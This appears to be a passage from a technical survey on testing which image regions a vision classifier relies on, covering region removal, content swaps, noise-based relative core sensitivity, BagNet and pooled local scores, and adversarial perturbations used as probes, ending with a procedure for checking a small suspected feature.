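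PatternLocal's developers tested it on *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark whose classes depend on shapes made of four square blocks. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for comparing explanation methods, gives each block a width of 8 pixels, so a shape covers about 6% of a 64 by 64 pixel image. XAI-TRIS creates suppressors by smoothing the background noise, which makes background pixels correlate with pixels of the shape.

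PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the shapes could move and rotate. But on smoothed backgrounds, two simple edge filters that use only the image, not the network, did as well or better. The shapes have sharp outlines, so detecting edges is enough to find them. The filters failed on example brain scans with soft-edged artificial lesions. A high score on a benchmark with crisp marks may therefore show only that a method is good at finding edges. Edge detection could also explain why maps highlighted the hospital tag in networks that did not use it.

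## Tests that change the image, and attacks used as probes

An attribution map can only suggest which part of an image a network uses. A more direct test is to change that part and see how the prediction changes. Experimenters usually blank the region, replace it with content from another class, or add noise to it. An iterative attack also changes the image, and some researchers use its perturbations to work out what a network has learned.

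### Blanking a region

Blanking a region tests whether the prediction stays the same without the region's content. But something has to replace that content, and the replacement can also affect the prediction. In the earlier example of the white square, a linear classifier that uses only the square gives a score of zero if the square is filled with grey, but confidently predicts the other class if it is filled with black. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that filling a region with a fixed colour does not necessarily remove information, and suggests blurring the region or inpainting it (generating plausible content to fill the gap).

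Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how black patches distort a classifier's predictions. They divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. As they blacked out more patches, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions had little to do with what the photograph showed.

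A vision transformer allows a cleaner test. It processes an image as a set of tokens, each a list of numbers representing one patch, so an experimenter can remove a patch by leaving out its token. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested this way often kept its original prediction after losing large parts of the image. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. For a ResNet, they found that retraining with half of the patches blacked out at random greatly reduced the problem. But the retrained network may use different features from the original, an objection that also applies to DiffROAR.

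The bias also affects methods that rely on blanking, such as LIME. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on a ResNet-50 with eight different filling colours and found that the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. They then blacked out the regions that LIME ranked highest. The ResNet's predictions changed about as fast as when they blacked out random regions, so this common check did not distinguish good explanations from meaningless ones.

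A small mark can be covered with a small blank, which should do less damage than blacking out a quarter of the image. But a sharp-edged black square can look like a feature. Blanking a region of the same size elsewhere in the image gives an estimate of how much of the effect comes from the blank itself. Dropping tokens is less precise for small marks, because removing an 8 by 8 pixel mark also removes at least 192 surrounding pixels.

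### Swapping in content from another class

Swapping a region for real content from another class avoids the hole that blanking leaves. A swap usually has a larger effect than blanking because it removes the region's support for the original class and also adds support for another.

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built ImageNet-9, the background benchmark used in the tests on robust networks. They cut out objects from nine broad classes and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. Because this leaves visible traces, they compared swaps that used a background from the same class with swaps that used one from a random class. Both kinds of swap contain editing traces, but only the random background can point to the wrong class.

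A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original images correctly, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. The background's class therefore accounts for only 6 of the roughly 20 percentage points lost with random backgrounds. The rest comes from editing or from losing the original scene, and without the same-class images the two effects couldn't be separated. The background's class had a larger effect on a ResNet-50 trained only on the nine classes, whose accuracy fell from 89.9% with same-class backgrounds to 75.6% with random ones.

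Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, some background made the network predict the background's class. As with LaVAN's noise, this does not mean that the network had relied on the original background. They estimated separately that the network needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly.

Transplanting a small mark into another image is the equivalent of a swap. One such test moved a source tag from a horse photograph to a picture of a Ferrari. The control is to paste a piece of the horse photograph that is the same size but doesn't contain the tag.

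### Adding noise and relative core sensitivity

Noise disturbs a region without removing it completely. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced the RIVAL10 dataset to test models with this kind of noise. It contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with hand-drawn outlines of each object and of parts such as wheels and beaks. The team added Gaussian noise to either the object or the background and measured accuracy. They used seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 30/255 to 210/255, and repeated each test ten times.

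The raw gap between the two accuracies is hard to compare across networks, because a network that resists all noise will have a small gap whatever it relies on. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided the gap by the largest value it could have. Let a_core be the accuracy when the noise leaves the core region clean, a_spur the accuracy when the noise covers only the core region, and ā their average. Then

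relative core sensitivity = (a_core − a_spur) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a given average, since accuracies lie between 0 and 1. If the average is 0.3, the largest gap is 0.6, between accuracies of 0.6 and 0. If the average is 0.9, it is 0.2, between 1 and 0.8. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means noise on the core region does more harm. The RIVAL10 paper calls this measure relative foreground sensitivity. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, applied the formula to core features in all 1,000 ImageNet classes and called it relative core sensitivity (RCS).

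Suppose one network is 60% accurate with noise outside the core and 40% accurate with noise on the core. Its average accuracy is 50%, so the gap could be at most 100 points, and its RCS is 20/100 = 0.2. Another network scores 95% and 85%. Its average is 90%, so the gap could be at most 20 points, and its RCS is 10/20 = 0.5. The second network has a smaller gap but depends more on the core in relative terms.

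Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that was 52.0% accurate with noise outside the core region and 12.1% accurate with noise on it, which gives a relative core sensitivity (RCS) of about 0.62. A second ResNet-50, trained with noise outside the core and a penalty on gradients there, had an RCS of 0.76 and almost the same clean accuracy, about 75%. They also tested 42 existing networks, among which convolutional designs had an average RCS of 0.41 and transformers 0.23.

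They concluded that transformers rely more on spurious features, but they tested only one noise level, a standard deviation of 0.25, and the result may depend on that choice. On RIVAL10, the transformers' relative sensitivity to the object rose with the noise level, while that of the ResNets stayed roughly constant. The same study found that Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the object to a similar extent in networks whose noise results differed widely, so the maps would not have shown these differences.

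Singla and colleagues reason that if noise in a region lowers accuracy, the network must use that region. But a network can also use a region where noise does not lower accuracy, as the white square shows. If the linear classifier that uses only the square gives each of the square's 64 pixels a weight of 1, its score is 32. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, clipped to valid brightness, lowers the average score to about 25.6 and makes it vary by only about 1.2, so the prediction never changes. Because this kind of noise averages out over a mark, the test can miss a mark that is bright and consistent.

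The masks are also better suited to larger features. Singla and colleagues found that their core masks often failed to cover the whole core region, so they expanded each mask by 30 pixels in every direction. This is sensible for most objects, but the mask for an 8 by 8 pixel mark would grow to 68 by 68 pixels, and the test would mostly measure the effect of the mark's surroundings.

### Networks whose local evidence adds up

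All these tests have to infer a region's influence from the outside. In some networks it is possible to read part of it off directly. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet by changing a ResNet-50 so that each unit in its last convolutional layer can see only a small square of the image. A linear classifier scores every square separately, and the network averages the results:

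score of class c = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ(c)

where sᵢ(c) is the score that square i gives to class c and N is the number of squares. The arrangement of the squares makes no difference. Each square's contribution is exactly sᵢ(c)/N, and nothing outside the square can affect it.

BagNet ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images when it used squares of 33 by 33 pixels, and for 80.5% when it used squares of 17 by 17 pixels. The second result is about the same as that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Small local features are therefore enough for fairly good classification. The scores also showed that BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by a spurious feature, fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to pose with their catch.

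To test whether ordinary networks use the same features as BagNet, Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 patches of 8 by 8 pixels that BagNet scored highest and gave the images to other networks. The probability that an ordinary ResNet-50 assigned to its leading class fell to 0.26 on average. Masking the patches chosen by four attribution methods, which had full access to the ResNet-50, lowered it only to between 0.38 and 0.55. The two networks therefore seem to rely on similar parts of the image. The masked patches covered about 13% of each image, so the masks themselves may have caused some of the fall, but that applies to all the methods.

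They also tested whether ordinary networks add up evidence from separate regions of an image. In BagNet, masking several well-separated regions together lowers the score by exactly the sum of the drops from masking each one alone. This was nearly true of VGG-16, an older design, for regions more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions between regions, so masking one region at a time can miss features that substitute for each other.

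### Reading local scores from ordinary networks

Many standard networks also end with an average. Their last convolutional layer produces a grid of feature vectors, global average pooling takes the mean of these vectors, and a linear layer turns the mean into class scores. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out that the order of the last two steps does not matter:

Θᵀ( (1/N) Σ hᵢ ) + b = (1/N) Σ ( Θᵀhᵢ + b )

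Here hᵢ is the feature vector in cell i, and Θ and b are the weights and constants of the linear layer. Applying this layer to each cell before averaging therefore gives a map of scores for each class without retraining, and the average of each map is exactly the network's output for that class.

Karjauv tested five networks on ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. Each image had a 7 by 7 grid of cells. The table shows the percentage of images in which at least one object cell predicted the correct class, the percentage of object cells that did, and the percentage of images in which at least one background cell did, before and after the object was hidden.

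| Network | Any object cell | Share of object cells | Any background cell | Any background cell, object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 93.7 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3 | 33.7 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 94.7 | 58.3 | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| Swin | 94.2 | 75.2 | 89.2 | 35.8 |
| MaxViT | 94.8 | 77.3 | 90.3 | 37.9 |

The last two columns show the main difference from BagNet. In Swin, a transformer, background cells predicted the correct class in 89.2% of images, but in only 35.8% once the object was hidden. Much of the evidence in those background cells must have come from the object. The map shows where evidence ends up in the network's grid, which may not match where it is in the image. Convolutional networks have the same problem to a lesser degree, because neighbouring cells have overlapping inputs.

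The high figures in the first column are less impressive than they look, because an image counts as correct if any one cell is correct. The same applies to ImageNet-A, the set of difficult photographs, where ResNet-50 classified 7.2% of images correctly but at least one cell predicted the correct class in 38.9%. Karjauv suggests that averaging often hides correct local evidence. That probably explains some of the gap, but 49 cells also have many more chances than a single output to include the right class.

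Masking an object can itself change the map. In a photograph of a garden spider, masking the spider made nearby cells switch from "spider web" to "garden spider". When Karjauv instead removed the spider by inpainting, the cells correctly predicted "spider web". Placing the same mask on the inpainted image made them switch to "garden spider" again, so the mask was responsible. Without the inpainting test, the switch could have been taken as evidence that the network used the web as a sign of the spider. This is only one image, but it illustrates why an experimenter should remove a feature in more than one way.

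Karjauv also followed the map during a 20-step PGD attack on one image, with "sombrero" as the target class. One location after another switched to "sombrero" until that class dominated the average. The readout can therefore show where in the grid an attack takes effect, which an ℓ∞ perturbation itself does not show.

The demonstration includes no success rates or comparisons between images, so it does not show how attacks usually progress. Counting the cells that have switched can also mislead, because the network averages the cells' scores. If 40 of 49 cells favour the correct class by 1 point and the other nine favour "sombrero" by 5, "sombrero" wins by 45 to 40. For a small mark, the size of each cell's score is more informative than its top class.

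### Do attacks reveal features?

If a PGD perturbation changes a prediction, the network must be responding to something in the perturbation, which could be a real feature of the class or a quirk of the individual network.

Ilyas and colleagues argued that it is often a real feature, based on the following experiment:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
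2. Use PGD to make a small change that leads a standard network to predict "cat".
3. Label the changed image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

With new classes chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training images had almost nothing to do with their labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations. In another version, every image of a class got the same new label, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. The visible content was then misleading, but the network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. The perturbations therefore contained patterns that help to recognise the class in real photographs.

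Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that this depends on how the attack finds its perturbations. He changed PGD so that it had to fool one network f without fooling ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same data:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · [ ∇ₓL(f, xₜ, target) + average over i of ∇ₓL(fᵢ, xₜ, y) ] )

The first gradient moves the image towards the target class for f, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class y. A real feature of the target class should affect all the networks, so the second gradient tends to remove it. The table compares the two attacks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last column shows the results of repeating the retraining experiment with fixed new labels.

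| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Modified attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The modified attack works almost as well as the original on the network it targets, but its perturbations hardly transfer to other networks. A new network trained on the perturbed images learns nothing useful about the class from the perturbations. It learns from the visible content instead, which has the wrong labels, so its accuracy falls below chance.

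Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile features. Each image was entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. With pixel values around −1 and 1, a linear classifier can withstand an ℓ∞ change of 0.9. A ResNet18 was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the 10,000 images, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 made it fail on almost every test image.

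Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that the perturbations that did not transfer to other models were not useful for training either, which supports their view that transfer depends on shared features. Standard PGD usually finds some features that predict the class, but a successful attack alone doesn't prove that it has.

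Transfer between networks could be used to test for small features. An experimenter could train several networks on data with a planted mark and several on the same data without it, then attack one of the networks trained with the mark. If the perturbation fools the other networks that learned the mark much more often than those that did not, it probably exploits the mark. Even then, the result may be only weak evidence of what the original prediction relied on.

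### Perturbations as a measure of spatial frequency

Some researchers infer a network's preferences from the average properties of many perturbations. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured spatial frequency, or how fine the detail in an image is. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies to fine texture.

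Researchers studied ResNet-18s trained in earlier work to imitate activity in seven areas of the human visual system, along with four comparison networks. They ran PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and kept only perturbations that made a correct prediction wrong. They used a Fourier transform to split each perturbation into frequencies and calculated the share of its total power in each band. They reasoned that an attack with a limited budget would concentrate on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive.

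Networks with more power between 28 and 56 cycles per image, a band important for human object recognition, were more robust (rank correlation 0.98). Robustness also rose with power below 3.5 cycles (0.87) and fell with power in the highest band (−0.81). This suggests that relying on the right frequencies makes a network robust.

Shao and colleagues then tested this by pushing new networks towards chosen frequency bands. They did so by scrambling all other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. The perturbations shifted to the intended frequencies, which is good evidence that the method measures something real. But networks pushed towards the 28–56 band became less robust, and those pushed towards low frequencies improved only modestly. The frequency preference therefore seems to accompany robustness in the original networks without being its main cause.

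The method is not suited to finding a small mark, because it discards position and a small mark spreads across frequency bands. At the extreme, changing a single pixel adds equal power at every frequency. Averaging perturbations by location would be a better probe, with ℓ2 perturbations rather than ℓ∞ ones, which change nearly every pixel by a similar amount.

### A procedure for a suspected small feature

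These tests measure different things, so combining them makes sense. The following procedure uses images that the network classifies correctly and that contain the suspected feature.

1. **Locate it.** Use several attribution maps, the local scores if the network ends with an average, and any knowledge of how the images were collected. Treat the result as a list of candidates, since maps can highlight marks that a network does not use and miss ones that it does.
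2. **Remove it.** Inpaint or blur the region, and repeat with a neutral colour. Remove an equally large region elsewhere as a control. Record the change in the class scores as well as the predictions, because a feature can affect the score without deciding the class.
3. **Transplant it.** Paste the feature onto images of other classes, in its usual position and in new ones. As a control, paste a region of the same size without the feature.
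4. **Attack inside it.** Run masked PGD with changes allowed only in the region. Find the smallest budget that succeeds, in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and check the result with an attack that uses no gradients.
5. **Attack outside it.** Repeat with changes allowed everywhere else, and again in a control region of the same size as the feature. Optimise each attack separately instead of cropping a finished one.
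6. **Compare.** If possible, run the same tests on a network trained without the feature.

Removing and transplanting the feature show whether the network relies on it. In this table, an effect means a change in the prediction that is clearly more common than in the controls.

| Removal | Transplant | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The network relies on the feature, which can override the rest of the image |
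| Effect | No effect | The network needs the feature but also needs other evidence, or recognises it only in its usual setting |
| No effect | Effect | The feature is enough to sway the decision, but the original images contain other evidence that can replace it |
| No effect | No effect | The feature does not decide the class, though it may still affect the score |

The attacks show where the network is vulnerable at a given budget:

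| Attack inside | Attack outside | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The vulnerability is concentrated in the feature |
| Fails | Succeeds | The feature is too strong to erase within the budget, or the network hardly uses it; an attacker can add enough contrary evidence elsewhere |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Either region can sway the decision, so compare the smallest budgets |
| Fails | Fails | The network resists both attacks, or the search is stuck; try a larger budget and an attack without gradients |

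The two tables need to be read together, because any result in one can occur with any result in the other. If removal and transplanting both have an effect but both attacks fail, the network probably relies on a high-contrast mark that the attack budget is too small to erase. If neither removal nor transplanting has an effect but the attack inside the region succeeds, the attack has probably added new evidence to a region that did not matter before.

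The attacks alone could easily mislead, as a linear classifier shows. Suppose that, in the earlier image with a white square and a faint tint, each pixel of the square has 40 times the weight of a tint pixel. The square then contributes 1,280 to the score and the tint 1,002. The square is strong evidence, because transplanting it onto an image of the other class, with a black square and a dark tint, changes the prediction (1,280 outweighs 1,002). It is also replaceable, because removing it from the original image does not change the prediction, since the tint supports the same class.

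| Where the attacker may change pixels | ℓ∞ change needed | ℓ2 change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the square | 0.89 | 7.1 |
| Outside the square | 0.046 | 10.2 |

The square supplies 56% of the score, but under an ℓ∞ limit, an attack outside it needs only about a twentieth of the budget that an attack inside it needs. Under an ℓ2 limit, the square is the easier target. An experimenter who used only one norm would get the wrong impression of where this classifier is vulnerable, and one who used only ℓ∞ could conclude that the square hardly matters.
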